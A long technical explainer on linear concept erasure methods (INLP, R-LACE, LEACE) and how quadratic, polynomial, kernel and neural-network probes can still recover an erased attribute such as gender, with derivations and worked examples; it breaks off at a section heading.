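# Quadratic and nonlinear probes after linear concept erasure: what they recover and where the signal lies

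## What linear concept erasure removes and how leftovers are measured

Concept erasure removes one chosen attribute from a machine-learning model's internal vectors while damaging the other information in them as little as possible. A neural network that processes text turns each input into a vector at every layer, usually several hundred or several thousand numbers long. This vector is the input's *representation* at that layer, written X. The attribute to remove is the *concept label*, written Z. To test whether X still contains information about Z, researchers train a *probe*, a classifier that predicts Z from X.

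An employer may use concept erasure to keep a hiring tool's decisions from depending on gender. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, delete a concept from a layer and watch how the output changes. Both uses can fail if the edit leaves the label in a form that later computation can use. The best-known methods are linear, meaning they aim to prevent recovery of the label by any probe that scores an input by a weighted sum of its coordinates. Quadratic probes and small neural networks can often still recover it.

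Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They cover twenty-eight occupations, of which professor is the most common (118,400 biographies) and rapper the least (1,406). The researchers took a binary gender label from the pronouns in each text, and they note that this leaves out people who do not fit it. The task is to predict the occupation from everything after the opening sentence. In their invented example, the classifier gets Nancy Lee's degree from Lehigh University and her years of experience in patient support and diabetes, but not the opening sentence, which says she is a registered nurse.

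For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified the women and the men who held it. With averaged word vectors as input, deleting first names and pronouns from the text reduced the correlation between that gap and the occupation's share of women only from 0.86 to 0.71. Other words evidently carry gender too, which is a reason to edit the vectors instead of the text. In the usual version of the experiment, X is the final-layer vector that BERT, a text-encoding network from Google, computes at a marker in front of the biography, and Z is gender. The erasure should preserve information about occupation, usually called profession in this literature.

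### Three linear methods

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, is the method of Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It starts from the identity matrix, $P_0 = I$. In round $i$ one trains a linear classifier with weight vector $\theta_i$ to predict the label from $P_i x$, rescales that weight vector to length one, $u_i = \theta_i/\lVert\theta_i\rVert$, and then updates

$$P_{i+1} = (I - u_i u_i^\top)\,P_i.$$

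The factor in brackets removes the component of each vector along $\theta_i$, so the classifier just trained gives every input the same score. (The method is named after the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors it maps to zero.) One round is rarely enough, because other directions predict the label almost as well. The researchers ran 300 rounds on the BERT biographies.

R-LACE, from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, sets up a contest instead. A linear classifier $\theta$ tries to lower its prediction loss $\ell$, while a projection $P$ that deletes $k$ dimensions tries to raise it:

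$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_k}\;\sum_{n}\ell\big(z_n,\;g^{-1}(\theta^\top P x_n)\big).$$

Here $g^{-1}$ turns the score into a prediction; in logistic regression, it maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The set of projections is awkward to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger, convex set: symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and sum to the number of dimensions kept. (The paper gives that sum as $k$, which conflicts with its definition of $P$.) The algorithm alternates gradient steps for $\theta$ and $P$, moving the matrix back into the permitted set after each step for $P$.

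Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the search with a formula. Write the label as a vector with a 1 in the position of the class and 0 elsewhere. Let $\Sigma_{XX}$ be the covariance matrix of the representations, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ the matrix of covariances between representations and labels, and $W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$, where $+$ marks the pseudoinverse. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, maps each vector to

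$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]),$$

where $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. Reading from the right, the formula centres the vector, rescales the space so that all directions have equal variance, picks out the part that covaries with the label, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. Among all edits made of a matrix and a shift that bring the covariance with the label to zero, this one moves the vectors least in mean squared distance.

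A small example from the same paper shows why the rescaling helps. Let $X_1$ and the label $Z$ each be $+1$ or $-1$ at random, independently, and let $X_2 = X_1 + Z$. Setting $X_2$ to zero erases the label with a mean squared change of 2. Replacing $X_2$ with $X_1$ also erases it, but with a mean squared change of only 1, because $X_1$ already predicts part of $X_2$. INLP and R-LACE allow only orthogonal projections, so they cannot make this smaller edit.

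### The equal-means theorem

Belrose and colleagues also established what any such method must achieve. Representations have *linear guardedness* when no linear predictor $b + Ax$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any non-negative loss that is convex in the prediction. A loss is convex if the loss at an average of predictions never exceeds the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is convex, as are squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines.

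Linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean representation, $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i] = \mathbb{E}[X]$ for all $i$. Equivalently, every coordinate of $X$ has zero covariance with every coordinate of $Z$.

The proof that equal means suffice takes one line. For any linear predictor,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b+AX,\,Z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal{L}(b+A\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z],\,Z)\big]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal{L}(b+A\,\mathbb{E}[X],\,Z)\big].$$

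The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, applied within each class. Because the loss is convex, replacing every member of a class with the class average cannot increase the expected loss. The equality holds because the class averages are assumed to coincide. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs $b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X]$ for every input, so it is at least the loss of the best constant predictor.

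Proving the converse requires only cross-entropy loss. If the best linear predictor is constant, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights must be zero at zero weights. For each class, that derivative is a nonzero multiple of the difference between the class mean and the mean of all other examples, so the two means must be equal.

A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that publishes the LEACE code, relates covariance to class means by $\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_j) = \mathrm{Var}(Z_j)\,\delta_j$, where $\delta_j$ is the mean representation of inputs in class $j$ minus the mean of inputs outside it. With a binary label there is only one such direction, up to sign, and a matrix produces linear guardedness if and only if it sends this $\delta$ to zero. *Mean-matching erasure* is any edit that equalises the class means.

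The theorem does not cover accuracy, because an error count is not a convex loss. Suppose nine women in ten sit at $+1$ on an axis and the tenth at $-9$, while men have the same values with the signs reversed. Both means are zero, so no linear predictor improves on a constant guess in cross-entropy, but a threshold at zero still classifies 90% of people correctly. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that a few outliers can pull a mean away from the bulk of its class. This is a weakness of their own method, mean projection, which deletes the difference between two class means. The method still outperformed INLP in their experiments.

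Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had earlier defined guardedness by accuracy, as the absence of any classifier in a given family that beats guessing the majority class. A loss close to that of constant guessing does not imply a similar accuracy. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) describe a classifier that always gives the correct one of two equally common labels a probability barely above one half, so it has perfect accuracy even though its loss is almost that of guessing.

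### Which methods reach equal means

LEACE makes the class means exactly equal on the data used to fit it; on fresh data they differ by sampling error. Belrose and colleagues showed that three earlier methods, mean projection, SAL and fair PCA, can also equalize the means, although their inventors had not proved it. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced SAL, which uses a matrix decomposition to find the directions of highest covariance with the label and deletes them. SAL equalizes the means if it deletes as many directions as the rank of $\Sigma_{XZ}$. Fair PCA, a variant of principal component analysis, does so with suitable settings.

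These exact methods differ in how much other information they destroy. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of Meta's language model LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. The loss with SAL was worse than the 2.90 of a baseline that predicts words from their overall frequency alone.

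INLP only approaches equal means, because each round removes the weight vector of a good predictor. That vector accounts for correlations among the coordinates, so it generally points in a different direction from $\delta$. Projecting it out leaves part of $\delta$ in place, and the next classifier is trained on what remains. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues proved this for linear regression, where the only direction that needs to be removed is the covariance between input and target, but INLP first removes a different one.

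The LEACE paper tests INLP and LEACE by erasing 18 coarse part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from single layers of BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier still scored above the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, the most that the differences among 18 class means can span. If BERT's word predictions get worse after INLP, an experimenter can hardly tell whether the cause is the loss of the tags or of the other few hundred dimensions.

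R-LACE comes much closer to full linear erasure while removing far fewer dimensions, but its solution depends on where gradient optimisation stops. When Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell applied it to the biographies, linear probes scored at most 2% above majority accuracy on the protected data. A pair of stacked binary classifiers, trained together to extract gender, still recovered a little gender information from held-out biographies. They concluded that the R-LACE solution did not generalise perfectly.

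### What linear guardedness leaves unprotected

Linear erasure does not guarantee protection against nonlinear probes. The INLP paper claims only linear guarding and says that the attributes "are not protected under non-linear classifiers". In its own experiments, a neural-network probe recovered gender from word vectors after INLP. The R-LACE paper repeats the warning and advises feeding the edited vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network.

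The stronger property is *nonlinear guardedness*: no predictor of any kind beats the best constant guess. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell supply a scale on which both properties sit. For a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, the usable information about the label is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}} \;=\; \inf_{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log c(Z)\big]\;-\;\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(Z\mid X)\big],$$

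the lowest cross-entropy that a constant guess $c$ can reach minus the lowest that a predictor $f$ can reach with the representation in hand. If $\mathcal{V}$ holds only linear predictors, a value of zero is equivalent to equal class means. If $\mathcal{V}$ holds every predictor, the quantity becomes ordinary mutual information, and zero requires X and Z to be independent. Equal means are a very long way from independence.

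Two linear classifiers applied in sequence can recover a concept after linear erasure. For example, if the data form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, and opposite quadrants share a gender, the two genders can have the same mean. A four-way linear classifier can still identify the quadrant, and a second linear classifier can predict gender from that label. This works because picking the highest-scoring class is a nonlinear step. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell trained such pairs to predict gender from biographies treated with R-LACE, and four to eight intermediate classes were enough to recover almost all the gender information. Classifiers trained for ordinary tasks do not necessarily reveal this much. The predictions of one trained to choose between two professions revealed much less about gender.

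Guardedness is also defined over a whole dataset, so women and men can have equal means overall but unequal means among nurses, as long as other professions offset the difference. The INLP paper already warned of this and, in its fairness experiments, trained each round's classifier on members of one randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that, after LEACE, the usual comparison of a probe with chance missed leakage within task classes on both datasets. It measured leakage by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, with 0.5 for guessing. Within task classes, AUROC was 0.771 on one dataset and between 0.860 and 0.900 on the other. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) used separate probes for each task class and similarly found that low linear leakage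 overall did not generally mean low leakage within the classes.

LEACE does at least add nothing. Its formula takes only $x$ as input, and processing a vector without consulting the label cannot increase the information the vector holds about it. EleutherAI's post describes an "oracle" version that does consult the label of each input. For a binary concept it shifts every vector by a multiple of $\delta$ that depends on the class:

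$$x' = x + \big(\mathbb{P}(Z=1) - z\big)\,\delta.$$

The edit is smaller and the means still match, but the shift now carries label information. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data, an effect EleutherAI calls *backfiring*.

### Scoring what is left

The simplest score is *leakage*, which is a probe's test accuracy after erasure minus the *majority baseline*, in percentage points. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always naming the most common class. Subtracting it is necessary because baselines differ. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) lists baselines of 53.7% for gender in the biographies and 50.1% and 63.1% for the concepts in two other text datasets. An accuracy of 64% would mean leakage of about 14 points where the baseline is 50.1% and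 about 1 point where it is 63.1%.

An eraser that sets every vector to zero would score well if researchers probed only for the erased label. They therefore also probe for a *control concept*, a different label that should remain as predictable after the edit. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, use profession as the control for gender in thirteen language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They compare erasers by limiting the loss in control accuracy to 1, 3, 5 or 10 points and recording the lowest leakage each eraser reaches within each limit.

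The results of Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues for BERT without further training show why both columns are needed. They first compressed the vectors to 300 dimensions, and always guessing the more common gender would have been right 53.52% of the time.

| Edit | Gender accuracy (%) | Leakage (points) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32 | +45.80 | 79.14 |
| INLP, 1 dimension removed | 98.98 | +45.46 | 79.09 |
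| INLP, 100 dimensions removed | 53.21 | −0.31 | 71.94 |
| R-LACE, 1 dimension removed | 52.48 | −1.04 | 78.86 |
| R-LACE, 100 dimensions removed | 52.77 | −0.75 | 77.28 |

INLP with 100 dimensions removed and R-LACE with one removed look equally good by leakage alone, but INLP lowered accuracy on the control concept, profession, by seven points, while R-LACE lowered it by about a quarter of a point. The slightly negative leakages mean that a probe did slightly worse on test data than a constant guess would have. Avitan and colleagues select edits by the absolute value of leakage, so an edit gets no credit for pushing leakage below zero.

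Measured leakage depends on the probe. On one dataset in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, a four-layer neural network found 2.8 points of leakage in the erased vectors, while a nearest-neighbour classifier found 7.2 in the same vectors. Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard a label is to learn. A probe can reach the same accuracy on a label it learns from fifty examples as on one that takes fifty thousand.

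*Minimum description length* takes that effort into account. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels. She must send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they already shared a probe $p$, the message would take $-\sum_i \log_2 p(z_i\mid x_i)$ bits, which is the probe's cross-entropy. They don't, so the message also needs bits to account for the probe.

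In the *online code*, Alice sends a first block of $t_1$ labels without compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end of the data. With blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, the total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

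The online code is shorter when a probe can learn a label from few examples, because compression starts early. Voita and Titov also tried a *variational code*, which directly counts the information in the probe's weights, and the two codes gave results that agreed. In their tests on the lowest layer of ELMo, an earlier language model, a probe predicted real part-of-speech tags with 93.7% accuracy and tags assigned to words at random with 96.3%. The online code needed 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones.

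After erasure, a longer message is better. For gender in the biographies, the maximum is close to one bit per person, the message length needed to send the labels without using the vectors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which proposes an eraser aimed at nonlinear probes, reports description length alongside probe accuracy for this reason. On average, the bits saved relative to the label's entropy cannot exceed the mutual information between X and Z, so a saving that holds up on new data shows that label information remains. If there is no saving, there may still be label information that this probe did not find with this much data.

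## How a probe can read a label when the class means are equal

After mean-matching erasure, a binary label divides the representations into two clouds of points with the same centre. A linear probe can't achieve a lower loss on them than constant guessing. But one cloud may be wider than the other, stretched in a different direction, or have more points far from the centre, and a probe with a curved boundary can use any of these differences. If both clouds are Gaussian, they can differ only in their covariance, because a Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance.

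### Two Gaussian classes with the same mean

Call the classes A and B. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be their shares of the data and $f_A$ and $f_B$ their probability densities. The rule with the fewest errors assigns a point $x$ to B whenever $p_B f_B(x)$ is larger than $p_A f_A(x)$. Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, derive it by writing the error rate as a function of the boundary and setting the derivative to zero. Equivalently, the rule chooses B when the logarithm of the ratio, $s(x)$, is positive. For Gaussian classes with means $\mu_A, \mu_B$ and class covariances $\Sigma_A, \Sigma_B$, this score is

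$$\begin{aligned}s(x) ={}& \ln\frac{p_B}{p_A} - \frac12\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_B}{\det\Sigma_A} - \frac12\big(\mu_B^\top\Sigma_B^{-1}\mu_B - \mu_A^\top\Sigma_A^{-1}\mu_A\big)\\ &+ x^\top\big(\Sigma_B^{-1}\mu_B - \Sigma_A^{-1}\mu_A\big) - \frac12\,x^\top\big(\Sigma_B^{-1}-\Sigma_A^{-1}\big)x.\end{aligned}$$

If the covariances are equal, the last term is zero and the best rule is linear. If the means are equal, one can measure $x$ from the common mean, so that $\mu_A = \mu_B = 0$. Every term containing a mean then drops out, including the linear one:

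$$s(x) = \frac12\,x^\top\big(\Sigma_A^{-1}-\Sigma_B^{-1}\big)x \;-\; \frac12\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_B}{\det\Sigma_A} \;+\; \ln\frac{p_B}{p_A}.$$

When the class means are equal, the discriminant reduces to a constant plus a quadratic form whose matrix is the difference of the inverse covariances. (Ghojogh and Crowley's two-class formula mistakenly uses the inverse of the difference $\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2$ instead of the difference of the inverses.) Statisticians call the general rule quadratic discriminant analysis. Narsky's *StatPatternRecognition*, a guide to classification software for particle physicists, calls the linear discriminant "useless" when the classes have a common centre but unequal spread. If class A is more compact than the other in every direction, the quadratic boundary is an ellipse around it.

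For a worked example in one dimension, let A be $N(0,1)$ and B be $N(0,4)$, so that B has twice the standard deviation, and let the classes be equally common. The inverse variances are 1 and 1/4, and the score becomes

$$s(x) = \tfrac38 x^2 - \ln 2,$$

which is positive when $x^2 > \tfrac83\ln 2 \approx 1.85$, or $|x| > 1.36$. The rule classifies 83% of A correctly but only 50% of B, because half of the wider class falls inside the threshold. Overall accuracy is 66%, against 50% for guessing.

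One coordinate adds a modest 16 points of accuracy, but representations have hundreds of coordinates, and the scores of independent coordinates add up. With ten coordinates of this kind, independent of one another within each class, the rule compares the squared length $x_1^2+\dots+x_{10}^2$ with 18.5. The squared length averages 10 in class A and 40 in class B. The rule classifies 95% of A and 92% of B correctly, for an accuracy of about 93%.

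Much smaller differences also add up across coordinates. If a coordinate's variance is 10% larger in B than in A, the best rule based on that coordinate alone is right 51% of the time, which few experimenters would notice is better than chance. The best rule based on 500 independent coordinates like it is right 77% of the time.

Real coordinates are correlated, but a change of coordinates reduces the general problem to this one. One can always find a linear map after which A has the identity matrix as its covariance and B has a diagonal matrix with entries $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$. In the new coordinates $y$, with equally common classes,

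$$s = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[\big(1-\tfrac{1}{\lambda_i}\big)\,y_i^2 - \ln\lambda_i\Big].$$

A direction's contribution depends only on its variance ratio $\lambda_i$, so a direction with very little variance in either class can contribute as much as the highest-variance one if their ratios are the same.

Classes with equal means can also have equal variances in every coordinate and still differ in the covariance between coordinates. Suppose the four-quadrant example from the previous section has one cluster at each of the points $(\pm1,\pm1)$, with opposite quadrants sharing a gender. Each coordinate then has mean 0 and variance 1 for both genders. The covariance between the two coordinates is $+1$ for one gender and $-1$ for the other, and a quadratic probe can recover the gender every time from the sign of the product $x_1x_2$.

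Fitting the rule takes more data than fitting a linear one. Each class needs at least one more example than there are dimensions, or its estimated covariance matrix has no inverse (*Robust discriminant analysis*, 2024). Researchers can also train a quadratic probe without estimating covariance matrices, by giving a linear classifier the squares and pairwise products of all the dimensions as extra inputs. For BERT base, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, this adds 295,296 inputs.

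### Estimating the label information in the covariances

Accuracy depends on where a probe draws its boundary. The mutual information between X and Z does not, and the covariance matrices give an estimate of it without any probe. Write $h$ for differential entropy, the average of minus the log density. Mutual information is the entropy of all the representations minus the average entropy within a class:

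$$I(X;Z) = h(X) - \sum_c p_c\,h(X\mid Z=c).$$

A Gaussian variable in $d$ dimensions with covariance $\Sigma$ has entropy $\frac12\ln\big[(2\pi e)^d\det\Sigma\big]$. Substituting this expression everywhere cancels the constants and leaves

$$\hat I = \frac12\Big[\ln\det\Sigma_{XX} - \sum_c p_c\ln\det\Sigma_c\Big],$$

half the difference between the log determinant of the total covariance and the mean log determinant of the class covariances. When the means are equal, the total covariance is just the average of the class covariances, and the estimate is zero only if all the class covariances coincide.

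For $N(0,1)$ against $N(0,4)$, the total variance is 2.5, and the estimate is $\frac12[\ln 2.5 - \frac12(\ln 1+\ln 4)] \approx 0.11$ nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A label with two equally common values holds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, or one bit.)

If the classes are Gaussian, this number is an upper bound on the true information. The formula then gives the class entropies exactly. The total distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, which is generally not Gaussian, and a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance (*Geometric Insights into the Multivariate Gaussian Distribution and Its Entropy*). The formula can therefore only overstate the first term, the entropy of the total distribution. In the example, the true value is about 0.093 nats, computed by numerical integration.

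An upper bound on information also limits accuracy. *Dimension Reduction by Mutual Information Discriminant Analysis* (Shadvar, 2012) quotes Fano's inequality, which relates information to the lowest achievable error rate. The form quoted there gives no useful limit for two classes, but a sharper two-class version does. If a probe's error rate is $e$, its binary entropy, $-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$, must be at least $1-I$ bits. With $\hat I = 0.16$ bits in place of $I$, no probe can exceed 73% accuracy. The optimal rule, as computed above, reaches 66%.

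The bound soon becomes too loose to use as coordinates are added. For the ten coordinates it is 1.1 nats, which is more than the label contains. The formula adds 0.11 nats for each coordinate, even though much of the information they carry about the label is redundant.

If the classes are not Gaussian, the estimate does not bound the information. An entropy-based upper bound on the information requires an upper bound on the total entropy and a lower bound on the class entropies (Ding and Ashok, 2021, *Bounds on mutual information of mixture data for classification tasks*). The Gaussian formula gives an upper bound on both, so it may subtract too much and fall below the true information. The estimate can even be zero when the classes are perfectly separable. The next subsection gives an example.

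One practical problem with erased representations is rank. A projection leaves the data with no variance in the deleted directions, so every covariance determinant is zero and the Gaussian entropy is minus infinity, as *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) mentions for singular class covariances. The formula then subtracts one infinite entropy from another, which is undefined. Because all classes lose the same directions, dropping those directions before taking determinants fixes this.

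The second problem is sampling error. Log determinants estimated from limited data are too low on average, and more so for a single class than for the whole dataset, so the information estimate is too high. *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* gives a correction, which can also be used to calculate the size of the error. If two classes follow the same Gaussian distribution in 768 dimensions, with 10,000 examples each, the true information is zero, but the uncorrected estimate averages about 7.7 nats.

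### Polynomial probes and matching moments

The equal-means theorem for linear probes extends to curved boundaries. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, consider probes whose score for each class is a polynomial of degree $N$ in the coordinates of $x$. They prove two results:

1. Suppose that for every order $n$ from 1 to $N$, every average of a product of $n$ coordinates, $\mathbb{E}[X_{i_1}\cdots X_{i_n}\mid Z=z]$, is the same in each class as in the whole dataset. Then no polynomial probe of degree $N$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss convex in the prediction.
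2. Conversely, if the best constant guess is optimal among degree-$N$ probes under cross-entropy, or under any loss that meets the same conditions on its derivatives, then all these averages must agree.

The proofs for polynomial probes repeat those for linear probes. A polynomial in $x$ of degree at most $N$ is a linear function of a longer vector that lists the coordinates of $x$, their squares, their pairwise products, and so on up to degree $N$. A polynomial probe on $x$ is therefore a linear probe on the longer vector, so the equal-means theorem applies to it. The means of the longer vector's entries are the moments of $x$ up to order $N$.

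For $N=2$, the condition is equal class means and covariances, which Quirke and Belrose's eraser, QLEACE, enforces. Even if the classes aren't Gaussian, some quadratic probe achieves a lower cross-entropy than guessing if and only if the class means or covariances differ. With enough data, the cross-entropy of a well-trained quadratic probe therefore tests only for differences in the first two moments.

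Two classes can have the same mean and variance but share no values. For example, class A could take the values $-1$ and $+1$ with equal probability, while class B is 0 with probability 3/4 and takes the values $-2$ and $+2$ with probability 1/8 each.

| Average of | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x^3$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x^4$ | 1 | 4 |

The first three moments agree, so linear, quadratic and cubic probes are all useless under convex loss. The fourth moments differ, and the degree-four score $x^2(4-x^2)$ separates the classes perfectly, since it equals 3 at both points of class A and 0 at all three points of class B. No lower degree can do so, because the points alternate B, A, B, A, B along the line, and a score that changes sign four times needs degree at least four.

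Adding a little Gaussian noise of the same size to both classes gives the distributions a density. The Gaussian information estimate is then also zero here, although the true information is close to the full 0.69 nats.

The same thing can happen across coordinates. Take three coordinates that are each $-1$ or $+1$, and let the label be the sign of their product. Within each class, any two of the coordinates are independent fair coin flips, so the two classes have the same means and covariances. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ is always $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, so a cubic probe reads the label without error. With $k$ coordinates instead of three, the classes first differ in moments of order $k$.

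Matching the classes' moments up to a given order protects against polynomial probes up to that degree, but guarantees nothing against probes of higher degree. If the representations are bounded and the moments match at every order, the class distributions are identical, which is nonlinear guardedness. Quirke and Belrose describe an eraser that would achieve this by moving each class's entire distribution onto a common one, but the eraser they derive matches only means and covariances. The number of conditions also grows quickly with the order. A 768-dimensional vector has about 295,000 distinct second moments and about 76 million third moments.

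### A probe can gain accuracy without lowering its loss

Like the equal-means theorem, these results do not cover accuracy. In the last example, quadratic probes do not reduce the loss, but the quadratic rule that chooses A when $x^2 > 0.5$ is 87.5% accurate. It correctly classifies every member of A and the three quarters of B that sit at zero.

A score can classify most points correctly and still have a higher cross-entropy loss than guessing. The score $x^2-0.5$, where positive values favour A, is 0.5 for every member of A. It is $-0.5$ for three quarters of B, which is correct, and 3.5 for the remaining quarter, which is wrong by a wide margin. The average score is 0.5 in both classes. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Here those penalties outweigh the gains from all the correct answers, so the expected loss is 0.86 nats,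 against 0.69 for guessing. Scaling the score down lowers the loss, but the best multiple is zero, which is equivalent to guessing.

Linear probes can also read a label when the class means are equal. The previous section gave an example with 90% accuracy, and a lopsided version does better. Let class A always be at 0, and let class B be at $-1$ with probability 0.9 and at 9 with probability 0.1. Both means are zero. A threshold at $-0.5$ classifies all of A and nine tenths of B correctly, so its accuracy is 95%. More generally, if a fraction $q$ of B sits far enough out to balance the rest, the threshold's accuracy is $1-q/2$, which approaches 100% as $q$ approaches 0.

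Ordinary Gaussian classes, without such outliers, can produce a smaller version of this effect. If class A is $N(0,1)$ and class B is $N(0,4)$, the one-sided rule that chooses B when $x > 1.36$ is 58% accurate. Linear accuracy above the majority baseline therefore doesn't prove that an eraser failed to equalise the means.

Whether a trained probe finds such a threshold can depend on chance. Researchers usually train probes with cross-entropy but report accuracy. Logistic regression trained on the examples used to fit LEACE has all its weights at zero. On fresh data, the class means differ slightly, so the fitted weights are tiny. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the score, so tiny weights can affect it as much as large ones.

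In the lopsided example, with equally many examples of each class, the probe's accuracy depends on the sample mean of B. If the mean is slightly below zero, the fitted probe correctly classifies the nine tenths of B at $-1$, and its overall accuracy is about 95%. If the mean is slightly above zero, the probe classifies only the outliers of B correctly, and its overall accuracy is about 55%. With 10,000 examples per class, a typical sampling error in that mean is 0.03, and the loss improves by less than 0.0001 nats in either case.

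The distinction also matters for fairness, because an employer acts on decisions rather than average scores. *LEACE* proves that equal class means are equivalent to a form of statistical parity in which every linear predictor has the same average output for each class. This parity can fail once a threshold turns the output into a decision. In the lopsided example, $x$ averages zero in both groups, but it is below $-0.5$ for 0% of A and 90% of B.

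Equal class means do not ensure that linear classifiers predict the group poorly, so a guarantee about their decisions needs a condition on accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues prove such a guarantee for two equally common groups. If no linear classifier predicts the group with accuracy more than $\varepsilon$ above guessing, then for any linear yes-or-no classifier, the difference in decision rates between the groups, summed over the two decisions, is at most $4\varepsilon$. The lopsided example reaches this limit, with $\varepsilon = 0.45$ and a summed difference of 1.8.

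### What kernel and neural-network probes add

For Gaussian classes with known covariances, no probe can beat the quadratic rule. Kernel and MLP probes can recover more only when the classes differ in higher moments.

A kernel probe scores a point by its similarity to a set of reference points $t_1,\dots,t_M$, often training examples. With the common Gaussian kernel, the score is

$$s(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\exp\!\big(-\lVert x-t_m\rVert^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

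a sum of bumps of width $\sigma$ with adjustable heights. In the example with $\pm1$ against 0 and $\pm2$, one bump at $-1$ and another at $+1$, with $\sigma = 0.5$, are enough. Members of A score 1 and members of B score below 0.04.

The power series of the exponential contains every power of the coordinates, so the class averages of these bumps depend on moments of every order. On bounded data, sums of bumps can approximate any continuous score arbitrarily closely. Therefore, if the class distributions differ in any way, some probe of this kind beats constant guessing in cross-entropy. A polynomial kernel of degree $N$ gives a degree-$N$ polynomial probe, which has the blind spots described in the previous subsections. This dependence on the kernel may explain why erasers fitted with one kernel generalise poorly to others, a finding from earlier work that *LEACE* mentions.

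An MLP probe builds its boundary from flat pieces. A hidden unit of the common ReLU type computes $\max(0,\,w^\top x+b)$, which is zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises linearly on the other. Write $(u)_+$ for $\max(0,u)$. Four units suffice for the same example:

$$s(x) = (x+2)_+ - 2(x+1)_+ + 2(x)_+ - 2(x-1)_+ .$$

This zigzag equals 1 at $\pm1$ and 0 at $-2$, 0 and 2. Two ReLU units can compute $|x| = (x)_+ + (-x)_+$, and thresholding $|x|$ is the optimal rule for telling $N(0,1)$ from $N(0,4)$. An MLP can therefore use differences in both covariance and higher moments, so we cannot tell from its success after linear erasure which of the two it used.

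Ravfogel and colleagues' stacked linear classifiers also form a network with one hidden layer, in which each intermediate class acts as a hidden unit. When the intermediate classes are the four quadrants, the first classifier has the weight vectors $\alpha(1,1)$, $\alpha(-1,1)$, $\alpha(-1,-1)$ and $\alpha(1,-1)$. As $\alpha$ grows, the probability it assigns to the correct quadrant approaches 1.

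Training may fail to find a boundary that a network can represent. Narsky tried to separate two round Gaussian clusters of 5,000 points each, centred at $(-5,-5)$ and $(5,-5)$, from a uniform background in the plane. A network with hidden layers of four and two units found one cluster and missed the other, although both are easy to see in a plot.

Quirke and Belrose cite evidence that networks learn to use means and covariances early in training and higher-order statistics later. An MLP probe trained briefly or on few examples may therefore behave much like a quadratic probe and miss label information that a longer run would pick up.

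In the extreme case, no practical probe can read the label. *LEACE* raises the possibility that a representation encodes a label cryptographically. The classes would then have different distributions, and the mutual information between the representation and the label could be a full bit, but no efficient method would decode the label under standard assumptions about computational complexity.

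## What nonlinear probes recovered after INLP, R-LACE and LEACE

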